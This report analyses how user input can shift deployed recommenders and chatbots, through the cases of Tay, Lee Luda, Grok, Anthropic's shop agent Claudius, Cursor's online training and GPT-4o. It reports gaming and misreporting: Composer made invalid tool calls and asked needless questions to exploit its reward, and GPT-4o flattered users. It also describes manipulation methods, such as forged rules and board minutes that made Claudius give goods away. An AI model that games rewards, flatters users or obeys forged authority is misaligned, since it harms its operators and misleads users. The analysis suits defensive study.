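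Yang and colleagues describe how attackers can measure the hidden minimum by uploading their own item and adding co-visits until the site recommends it. In the live tests, the researchers chose the items beside which the target should appear, opened the pages together in one browser session, and checked the recommendations. They repeated this for about 21 days, and their diagram of the procedure marks a period of 48 to 72 hours. If that was the wait before each check, successful attacks took at most two to three days, and possibly much less, because the researchers would not have seen a change until they checked.

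In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues uploaded two three-minute videos to YouTube and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. After 65 views of the first and 68 of the second, YouTube recommended the second video to a new account that had watched only the first. Not counting YouTube's processing time, one person watching 20 pairs a day would have needed about three and a half days to supply that many views, and 100 people watching at the same rate would have needed about 50 minutes.

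Attackers can also generate fake visits from real users' accounts. Zhang and colleagues showed that someone who controls a public Wi-Fi hotspot can alter unencrypted web pages so that a user's browser secretly opens chosen videos. If the user is logged in, YouTube records the visit as theirs. The researchers found the method feasible and sometimes effective on real services. Filters that look for suspicious accounts would have trouble detecting these visits, because the accounts have long histories of genuine use. The method has since become harder as more web pages are encrypted.

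Yang and colleagues suggest that a site could defend itself by requiring a CAPTCHA, counting only visits by registered users, or rounding the view counts it publishes. Showing 3,827 views as "2,000+", for example, would make it harder to calculate how many fake visits an attack needs.

### Changing one person's recommendations

Most of Xing and colleagues' experiments changed what a single person saw. They used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site. The person's YouTube, Google or Amazon history then included videos, searches or product views that the person never chose. The table shows the results.

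| Service | Forged input | Success | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | Videos related to the target | All 100 channels on new accounts, and 14 of 22 volunteers | Unknown, but YouTube still used videos watched two weeks earlier |
| Google, recent searches | 1–3 search terms | 44% of target pages already on the first page of results moved up | Ten minutes or four searches |
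| Google, long-term history | 25 search terms | 17% of target pages already on the first page moved up | 72% were still promoted after 60 more searches |
| Amazon home page | One product view or search | About 78% of best-sellers | Until newer activity replaced it |

The changes appeared almost at once. Google accepted up to about 50 forged searches per minute without flagging them, so submitting the 25 terms took about half a minute.

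The two Google attacks illustrate a trade-off that also appeared in the theory of averaging learners. A system with a short memory is easy to corrupt but soon recovers. On ten volunteers' accounts with long search histories, 97% of the previously successful attacks on recent searches still worked, compared with 78% of those on long-term history. Years of honest searches gave some protection against a lasting change and almost none against a ten-minute one. (The 17% in the table is generous, because Xing and colleagues tried up to 25 different sets of search terms for each page and kept the best.)

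Popularity also mattered on Amazon. For randomly chosen products, forged product views worked at least half the time if the product ranked in the top 2,000 of its category, and less often further down. Unpopular products had few links to others that an attacker could exploit. The co-visit formula favors obscure items, but it describes a different attack, in which fake co-visits create new links. Xing and colleagues relied on links that already existed between products.

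A change to one person's recommendations is not drift. An attacker who put the forged requests on a busy website could change many people's recommendations, but each victim would have to visit the page. Fake co-visits change a count that all users share, so they can affect people who have had no contact with the attacker.

### Ethical limits of live tests

Researchers cannot try to corrupt a platform at scale without misleading its users and harming its sellers. Zhang and colleagues used their altered router only against accounts they had created. Xing and colleagues uploaded their own video to promote. They also recruited volunteers, and for the test on the volunteers' accounts they chose a channel whose videos averaged about 2,000 views.

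A target obscure enough for a responsible live test also needs few fake co-visits, so these tests reveal little about the effort needed to change the ranking of a video with a million views. They also cannot show what happens when thousands of hostile users act together and the platform responds. The most relevant live tests date from 2013 to 2019, and the platforms may have changed their recommenders considerably since then.

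### How late YouTube removes fake views

Observing a platform avoids the ethical problem. In *Fake views removal and popularity on YouTube*, Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues (2024) recorded hourly view counts for 270,133 videos from 1,064 French news and politics channels during each video's first week. Viewers cannot take back a view, so a falling count means YouTube has removed some it considers fake. New views can hide a removal within the same hour, so Castaldo and colleagues estimated the true number of removed views from a smaller set of more frequent measurements.

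By this estimate, YouTube removed 22.5 million views, about 0.5% of the total, and corrected 78.5% of the videos. It made most of the removals in a daily batch around 5 p.m. Videos typically collected most of their views on the first day and had most of their fake views removed on the second. About 10% of the removals came before a video had reached 80% of its audience, and 54% came after it had stopped collecting views.

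Suppose a platform trained its recommender every few minutes, as ByteDance does, and removed fake views once a day. An attack could take effect almost immediately and would then have an average of 12 hours before the next removal. Deleting the views would not undo their effect on the model's weights, which would move back only as honest clicks arrived or if the operator restored an earlier version.

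Fake views may help to promote videos on YouTube, but this is uncertain because its recommender may ignore suspicious views long before the public count falls. Videos whose view counts YouTube corrected late were about three times as popular as those whose counts it corrected early. Castaldo and colleagues suspect that fake views helped to promote the videos corrected late, but stress that they cannot prove it. Popular videos may simply attract fake views for longer.

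Across channels, fake views were roughly proportional to real ones, so bigger channels had about the same share of fake views as smaller ones. This fits the case in the previous section where the number of hostile users grows with the service. The published equation seems to have the two quantities swapped, since as printed it would give every channel at least 60 times as many fake views as real ones.

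### Coordinated blocks and reports on Twitter

Hostile users can also reduce someone's reach. In 2023 Twitter published the code of its recommendation algorithm, and the security researcher Federico Andres Lois found that unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports lowered an account's reputation score. According to Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE*, networks of automated accounts could use this to make a person appear less often in recommendations. Lois wrote that the design "allows for coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse".

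The international catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the finding, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) reproduces the entry with a severity rating of 7.5 out of 10. The entry describes the weakness as "exploited in the wild in March and April 2023", but reading the code is not evidence of real attacks. The entry does not give the number of accounts that took part, how far anyone's score fell or how long it took, so no drift time can be calculated from it. GCVE (2023), another vulnerability database, lists the entry as disputed.

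Twitter replied that letting these signals lower an account's ranking was a deliberate design decision, not a security flaw. This was a reasonable argument, since blocking and muting are among the clearest ways for people to tell a platform what they don't want to see. But a score based only on the number of blocks would fall equally whether a thousand people blocked an account as part of an organised campaign or because they had all seen the same abusive post.

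## Public chatbots steered by their users: Tay, Lee Luda, Grok and a shop-keeping agent

Researchers keep their live tests small to avoid harming the public, but hostile users of public chatbots don't show the same restraint. Four cases have enough dates for a rough timeline. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, Lee Luda was a South Korean companion chatbot, and Grok is xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Claudius was an AI agent that ran a snack shop in the Wall Street Journal newsroom.

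| | Tay | Lee Luda | Grok | Claudius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch or change | Launch on 23 March 2016 | Launch on 22 or 23 December 2020 | Code change on 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | Opened to about 70 journalists in November 2025 |
| First recorded bad output | Within hours | 1–8 January 2021 | 8 July | Within days |
| Operator's first action | Probably the same day | Public defence on 8 January | Investigation on the morning of 8 July | New version after a week |
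| Withdrawal | Just after midnight | 11 January | About 3 p.m. on 8 July | End of the test after three weeks |
| Total time | 16 hours | About 20 days | 16 hours | Three weeks |

The definition of drift requires user input to cause a lasting change in how a system treats many people. Only the snack shop clearly fits it, although reports often describe Tay and Luda as bots that users taught to misbehave.

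### Tay

Microsoft built Tay to chat with Americans aged 18 to 24. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, and expected it to pick up more language from its conversations. A few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay also began posting offensive tweets within hours of the launch.

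The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before signing off just past midnight. Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute, so 200 hostile messages, the number of hostile ratings in Hillel and colleagues' main experiments, would have taken up two minutes of its output.

Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and that the company had made a critical oversight. Lee did not name the vulnerability, but the most likely candidate is that Tay would tweet almost anything a user typed after the words "repeat after me". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) attributes many of the worst tweets to this behavior.

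The 4chan post supports Microsoft's claim that people coordinated. But a bot that echoes a sentence on command has not learned anything, so we can't measure a drift time for these tweets. An attacker needed only one message to make the bot post an offensive reply in public immediately.

Some offensive tweets had no such prompt. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as evidence that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also lists the case as poisoning, in which users skewed Tay's training data through the "repeat after me" function.

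Outside experts disagreed at the time about whether Tay had learned from its users, and none had access to the system. In the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online*, the computer scientist Kris Hammond denied that Tay had learned racism and said it had most likely reflected what people told it. Caroline Sinders, who worked on chatbots at another company, called it "a really good example of machine learning". The founder of an AI start-up, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database, guessed from Microsoft's earlier work that Tay kept adding its own conversations to the text it drew on.

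In *TayAndYou*, Smerity argued instead that Tay was toxic before any user reached it. One of its apparently witty replies exactly copied a tweet from a month earlier, and many of the replies that drew the most attention were near-copies of old text. Smerity concluded that Tay might not have learned from its conversations at all.

Tay's contradictions fit this explanation fairly well. Within 15 hours, it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also tweeted "i love feminism now". A bot that recycles old tweets by people with opposing views would contradict itself whatever its users said to it. If Tay had been learning from a one-sided campaign, its answers should have moved in one direction during the day. Checking this would require comparing its answers to the same neutral question, given early and late in the day to people outside the campaign. None of these accounts includes such a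 comparison, and Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets. Tay may still have learned from its users, but the case is weak evidence that it did.

Microsoft seems to have acted before it took Tay offline. Tay first gave a user a reply that seemed to support Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the games industry. Later that day, it answered questions on the subject with one of a few nearly identical statements condemning the campaign. The Washington Post inferred that Tay's staff, who included editors, had stepped in. The condemnation may instead have come from a filter written before launch, since Microsoft said it had prepared many. If staff wrote it after launch, the detection delay was well under 16 hours, and they spent most of the remaining time patching single topics while the bot sent 100 tweets a minute.

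Microsoft had expected Tay to do better because of XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it released in China in 2014, according to Santa Clara University's *a tale of two chatbots*. Some 40 million people were using XiaoIce by Tay's launch, and Lee called the experience great. If both bots handled conversations in the same way, the difference must lie mostly in who used them and where. Tay's tweets were public, so trolls had an audience, and others could see and copy any trick that worked. However, Microsoft did not publish the two designs side by side, so a feature such as "repeat after me" could also explain the difference. XiaoIce does show that a large number of users is not enough by itself to ruin a chatbot quickly.

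Tay's successor Zo ran on social networks from 2016 to 2019. Microsoft designed it to shut down conversations about politics and religion, and it left the chat if the user persisted. It also refused many harmless conversations.

### Lee Luda

The start-up Scatter Lab launched Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* reports that in early January it had more than 320,000 users and had held 70 million conversations. That is about 220 per user in under three weeks, so the figure probably counts message exchanges rather than whole chats.

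Some users openly posted instructions, with screenshots, for turning Luda into a "sex slave", according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). Luda also made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people. The Korea Times (2021) reported that users explained online how they had "trained" Luda to talk about sex.

*Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) classified 639 conversations that users had posted to a Luda message board between 1 and 8 January. About 23% involved hate speech, controversial issues, sexual perversion or harassment, while 42% were friendly or romantic. In nearly half, the user did not seem to be testing the bot. Some users got past the safety system by leading Luda into sexual replies without using explicit words.

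These percentages do not measure how many of Luda's users were hostile, because people choose which screenshots to post and probably favour the odd or shocking ones. Cho and colleagues also ended their sample when trolls started to arrive, so later posts may have been more hostile.

In some conversations about hate speech and social issues, Luda raised the controversial subject first, and astonished users reported it to the board. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that trolls had taught it. The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) says that a personalisation feature let users train the bot. But if a user's chat history changed only the replies that user received, that change was not drift.

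South Korea's privacy regulator later found that Scatter Lab had collected billions of messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, through two other services, one of which offered dating advice. The company trained Luda's model on them and put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Luda answered users by selecting a message from this database. Its hateful replies were therefore messages that real people had written in private chats. Users could steer Luda towards such messages, but nothing in the regulator's description suggests that they could add new ones for other people to receive.

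On 8 January, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, rejected the comparison with Tay because Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations. The company planned to train Luda on the hostile conversations, with guidance on what was acceptable, and to apply the first results before the end of March. It suspended Luda on 11 January, so the public almost certainly never used a version trained on those conversations.

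A chatbot that never changes can still seem to get worse as more people use it. Suppose that one in 100,000 of Luda's replies was hateful. A pre-launch test with 20,000 exchanges would probably have found none, but 70 million exchanges would have produced about 700. If the first screenshots had appeared in the second week, the public could have concluded that users had corrupted the bot in two weeks. Users who share methods make this mistake more likely, because they concentrate their messages on subjects where bad replies are common. An operator can check whether the system has changed by asking it the same test questions at launch and again later.

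Luda stayed online for 20 days before the suspension partly because the company had decided to keep an imperfect product running, so those days don't measure a detection delay either. Kim said the company had expected users to abuse Luda and had blocked certain words from the start, though it knew that keyword filters could not stop everything. Pressure to withdraw Luda grew when users of the dating service found that it might be revealing their private messages, including names and bank details. By 10 January there was a hashtag campaign to shut it down.

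Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab decided on 15 January to discard the database and the conversation model. Luda returned on 27 October 2022, a year and nine months after the suspension. The new version wrote its own sentences instead of selecting human ones, and Scatter Lab had added a model to detect abuse and penalties for abusive users. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that 99.56% of its replies in a random sample were safe. At the first version's volume of 70 million exchanges, the other 0.44% would be about 308,000 replies, though many might be much milder than the remarks that made the news in 2021.

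### Grok

People on X can tag Grok under a post, and it replies in public. On 8 July 2025, it began posting antisemitic remarks, praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a code change made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The change had unexpectedly brought back old instructions about how to read users' posts.

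xAI tested the instructions by removing some at a time and identified three that caused the behaviour. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together they made Grok continue in the spirit of whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

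The context channel is at its fastest here, because a hostile user's post could affect Grok's next reply without Grok having to learn anything first. In one exchange, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had posted about children who died in a Texas flood. Users asked Grok what it had meant by a remark about the surname. They then asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler.

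The 16 hours can be roughly split into detection time and response time. xAI said it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. If that means between 6 a.m. and noon Pacific time, xAI noticed them 7 to 13 hours after the change and took another 3 to 9 hours to switch the bot off, at around 3 p.m. About an hour later, according to the times in Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), Grok's account announced that work to remove the posts was under way. xAI had also begun to block hate speech before Grok could post it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

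Another possible explanation is that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This resembles one of the three lines that xAI later blamed. The code change seems the more likely cause, since the worst posts appeared within a day of it and about two days after the weekend, but the two sets of instructions may well have reinforced each other.

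Elon Musk, who owns xAI, first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, which agrees with the company's account. On 12 July, however, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions, and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (reproduced in Maginative, 2025). On this view, the model had already learned the behaviour from its training data, and the instructions only brought it out.

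Both could be true, since an instruction to match a thread's tone does more damage in a model that readily produces hate speech. A clean test would have been to remove the old instructions and change nothing else. But xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so the bot's later behaviour doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

The operator, not the users, started this by releasing a bad change, as with the faulty GPT-4o update. The 16 hours therefore run from that release rather than from the first hostile input. Users supplied much of the content and probably made the failure more noticeable.

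xAI had already had trouble with its instructions twice that year. In February, an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, someone made an unauthorised change after which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI then promised that staff would no longer be able to change the instructions without review. In July the harmful instructions came in with a change to other code, which a review of the prompt alone could easily miss.

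Musk also created an opening for actual data poisoning when, on 21 June, he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training Grok. Czopek found numerous false replies, including claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Grok 4 came out 18 days after the request. There is no evidence that xAI trained it on these replies without checking them, but if it had, users' posts would have taken that long to affect the public.

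### The newsroom shop

Anthropic's agent Claudius had the goal of making a profit by selling snacks. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the workplace chat service Slack. The start-up Andon Labs built the hardware and software. Anthropic first tested Claudius on its own staff. When they eventually grew tired of trying to trick it, the company invited Wall Street Journal reporters to try, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

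Joanna Stern of the Journal described what followed in an article that To Vima republished. Claudius stuck to its rules while only a handful of colleagues had access. Then the newsroom opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. The reporter Katherine Long spent hours, exchanging more than 140 messages, persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, cited a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero.

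Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

No training took place between the messages and the price cuts, so the weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not change. But the new prices applied to everyone in the newsroom, including people who had never argued with the bot. This meets the definition of drift because a few users changed how the system treated many others, and the change outlasted the conversations that produced it. For the first giveaway, the drift time was a matter of hours, and the hostile count was at most the number of messages in one long argument.

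The drift-time formula from the first section does not work well here, because it assumes that hostile inputs add up regardless of who sends them. Long's messages depended on Claudius's replies, so 70 people could not have finished the same argument 70 times faster. But 70 people can try different arguments, and only one has to succeed. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^70, or about 97%. A bigger group helps because it tries more ideas, and once one works the others can copy it, as people did when they passed around "repeat after me" or ways of getting past Luda's filter.

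After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched the newsroom to a second version, which had a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. They had designed this version in response to similar problems at Anthropic's own offices, not to what the reporters did. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused requests for lower prices.

Long then produced a PDF purporting to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation meant to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the Journal's staff. Fake board minutes suspended Seymour's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed the message on to Seymour, who accepted it after some hesitation, and everything was free again. The whole test lasted three weeks, so the second version failed within two weeks.

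Results from Anthropic's own shops suggest why a supervising agent, Seymour, was of limited use. After Seymour was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also reduced the shop's revenue. Seymour refused more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

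Forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before making an offer, worked better. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts. Neither measure directly protects against forged documents, and Anthropic says it added no sophisticated new defences against manipulation in this phase. It suspects many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested to Stern that the accumulating messages had made it harder for Claudius to keep track of its goals. If so, even honest conversation could make such an agent easier to manipulate over time.

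The newsroom case is a poor guide to how quickly an operator would react. Anthropic wanted people to break the system and let them continue, and the model had fewer safeguards than Anthropic's customer versions. The reporters also had little to lose, and a profitable vending machine would have been less interesting to write about.

### What the 16-hour figures measure

The 16-hour figures for Tay and Grok both end when the operator switched the bot off, so they don't show how long users typically take to corrupt a public chatbot. If users did change Tay's behaviour, they needed less than 16 hours, and probably much less, since the offensive tweets began within hours of launch. Grok could repeat a user's tone in its next reply. Had xAI noticed the problem six hours later, Grok's figure would have been 22 hours, with no change in how quickly users affected the bot.

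Incident collections usually lack the detail needed to tell how quickly a system changed. The date fields in the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm from AI systems, are precise only to the day, so a change that took six minutes would look the same as one that took 16 hours.

The cases are also far from a random sample. Offensive replies on a public network attract news coverage, especially when the operator is well known and the failure is sudden. If hostile users attacked 100 chatbots, and ten misbehaved within a day while the other 90 held out or changed too slowly for anyone to notice, news reports would cover only the ten. XiaoIce is included here only because Microsoft mentioned it when apologising for Tay.

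The same selection hides some of the most harmful kinds of drift. A chatbot that gradually became more willing to give bad medical advice in private conversations might harm more people than Tay did without producing a famous screenshot. Researchers would need the operators' own logs to find such changes or to count the attacks that failed.

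## What operators report about update speed, detection and withdrawal

Few operators publish their logs, but some have described how they update their systems and what went wrong. Cursor has reported how often it retrained its coding models on users' behaviour. OpenAI has given dates for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and a Google researcher has described how spammers tried to mistrain Gmail's filter.

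### Cursor's live training

Cursor first trained on live users with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Users press the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p:

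> expected reward for showing it = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore teaches Tab to show a suggestion only when the chance that users will accept it is at least 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other factors. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the improvement came from leaving out bad ones.

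Hostile users could exploit this threshold to suppress good suggestions or promote bad ones. Suppose honest users accept a kind of suggestion 40% of the time and hostile users always reject it. Tab would learn to stop showing it once hostile users gave more than 37.5% of the responses. To promote a bad suggestion that honest users accept only 10% of the time, hostile users would have to give about 17% of the responses and always accept. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so attackers could probably reach shares that large only for code that few other people write. But once Tab stops showing a suggestion, honest users can no longer accept it, so the error could persist, like the hidden restaurant in the bandit example.

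The training method also explains why Cursor updated so often. It works properly only with responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version are a less reliable guide to how the new one should change. Cursor therefore had to release each version to collect the data for the next, and in 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson and colleagues describe these steps:

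1. Cursor serves the current version and records how people respond to it.
2. It turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into reward signals.
3. It calculates how to change the weights and applies the changes.
4. It tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, it deploys the new version and starts again.

The whole process took about five hours. In the first section I put the average wait in such a system at 2.5 hours, but I assumed that training and testing take no time, and for Composer they take up part of the five hours. An interaction at the start of the collection period waits the full five hours, and one at the end waits only for training, testing and deployment. The average is therefore between 2.5 and 5 hours, and the hypothetical campaign of 100 users would take about 5 to 7.5 hours instead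 of 5.

### What one user can change

Composer needs large batches because feedback from live users is noisy. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the engineer Dmytro Dzhulgakov explains that a model in simulated training can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows fairly precisely what worked. A real user provides only one attempt at one task, so Cursor has to average over many users to see a pattern.

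Averaging dilutes each person's influence. If a typical session takes 100,000 tokens and a round uses two billion, the round covers 20,000 sessions. A hostile user with 20 sessions a day would supply about four of them, or 0.02%, and a hundred such users about 400, or 2%. Large batches also delay everyone's influence, because no session has any effect until the batch is complete.

The experiments with poisoned training data suggest that honest input dilutes an attack mainly when that input concerns the behaviour being attacked. If the 400 hostile sessions all involved one little-used software library, they could make up most of that round's feedback on that library, and honest feedback on other topics would probably do little to dilute them.

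Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If a company had 50 programmers, a model trained only on them would suit them better, but five hostile employees would make up 10% of its users.

In their post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder for a model to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". That is reasonable for honest users, but the post doesn't discuss hostile ones, who could keep code with a security flaw and complain about the safe version. Whether this would work depends on the reward signal, which Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, declined to describe in the interview.

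The published effects of the loop are modest. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Cursor gave different versions of the model to different users at the same time. Code written by the updated model stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not report how many rounds of training this took, so I can't calculate a rate of change per update. These averages would also barely change if the model became much worse at one rare task.

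The tests before each release have a similar gap. Robinson (2026) reports in *Recursive Model Improvement* that CursorBench consists mostly of tasks from Cursor's own code. This is sensible for checking general engineering ability, but hostile users could change how Composer handles a library that Cursor never uses, and the score might not fall.

### Two faulty rewards

Cursor's Composer learned to exploit its reward in two ways, even though nobody was attacking it. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests it sends to edit files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could not earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

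The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

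Williams and colleagues' simulated booking assistant similarly learned to talk users out of booking after a filter removed its more obvious lies. The broken tool calls suggest a further risk that, if a filter for hostile feedback discards every conversation that looks suspicious, the model could learn to make its own failures look suspicious. An operator can reduce this risk by checking whether the model's behaviour affects which conversations the filter removes.

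Cursor did not report how long either problem lasted before staff noticed it, or mention reverting to an earlier checkpoint. It apparently fixed both problems by changing the reward and continuing to train. If so, users kept encountering some of the unwanted behaviour until later versions had unlearned it.

### After the SpaceX purchase

It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour loop. In the spring 2026 interview, Cassano said that Cursor was releasing a new version every few hours and trying to shorten the interval. Users were responding to most of Composer's edits within an hour at the time, but he expected to lengthen the interval later because a model that works alone for hours gets feedback less often.

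Later accounts don't mention the loop. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training on many more synthetic tasks. In his mid-2026 talk, Robinson described a slower process in which ratings, comments and A/B tests help Cursor design tests and training tasks for its next model.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and Cursor's description of the next version, Grok 4.7, describe long training runs but do not mention continuous updates from users. At the end of November, SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Cornelißen (2026), in *Cursor wird Grok Build*, reports that the editor, its agent sessions and other companies' models should work as before, but this does not settle whether the continuous updates are still running. Their absence from the launch announcements is only weak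 evidence that they have stopped, since a company has little reason to describe an unchanged process in every announcement.

Users' behaviour can also influence new models more slowly, through their training data. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording real developers working with agents. A hostile session could therefore have influenced a later model even if it was not used in the five-hour loop.

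Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* promises not to train on the data of anyone who turns on Privacy Mode. *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, a thread on Cursor's forum, quotes the company as saying that more than half of its users had turned it on. Hostile users would leave it off, so they would make up a larger share of the users who contribute data. For example, if 100 of 10,000 users are hostile and half of the honest users opt out, the hostile share rises from 1% to about 2%.

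xAI made a similar change to its own terminal tool, which was already called Grok Build. In July 2026 a user reported that the tool had uploaded private files, including passwords. xAI then turned data retention off by default, according to Willison (2026), and Elon Musk promised to delete what users had uploaded. This was clearly better for privacy, but the people who still share their data under such a policy are a smaller group, and attackers can choose to join it.

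Of the other products, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the shortest reported update interval in early 2026. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a retailer's blog post that relays statements by Musk, reports weekly upgrades and an invitation to users to send feedback. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying a version, collecting feedback, learning from it and running A/B tests. Both sources are weak, and neither establishes that xAI trained directly on users' ratings. If it did, ratings would take at least three and a half days on average to affect the model, so the campaign of 100 users would typically take at least that long, however fast they worked.

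### How users' ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter them

OpenAI updated GPT-4o much less often than Cursor updated Composer, but it published how long it took to notice and withdraw a bad version. Ratings from ordinary users, not attackers, contributed to the problem, which arose in training before the release.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April 2025 update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

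An invented example shows how a new signal can weaken an old one without changing it. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the votes have weight w and the main signal has the rest:

> frank answer's lead = (1 − w) × (0.8 − 0.6) + w × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.2 − 0.6w

The frank answer loses its lead when the votes have a third of the weight. At a weight of 0.2, it is still ahead by 0.08. Suppose that another change to the training also favours flattery, by 0.1. That change alone would leave the frank answer ahead by 0.1, but with the votes added, the frank answer falls behind by 0.02. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and its early assessment was similarly that changes which looked beneficial individually might together have made the model more flattering.

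Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which don't involve users, on maths, coding, chat performance and personality. None of its tests for deployment tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

The A/B test also gave good results, because the small number of people who tried the new model liked it. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added to the reward. The test was therefore poorly suited to finding out whether people liked the answers for bad reasons.

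An A/B test might be better at catching an attack. If hostile users made a chatbot rude to everyone, honest users in the test would presumably dislike it. They would be much less likely to notice a false claim about one obscure product, because few of them would ask about it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test scores and approval from users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block future releases, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It also began adding tests for sycophancy.

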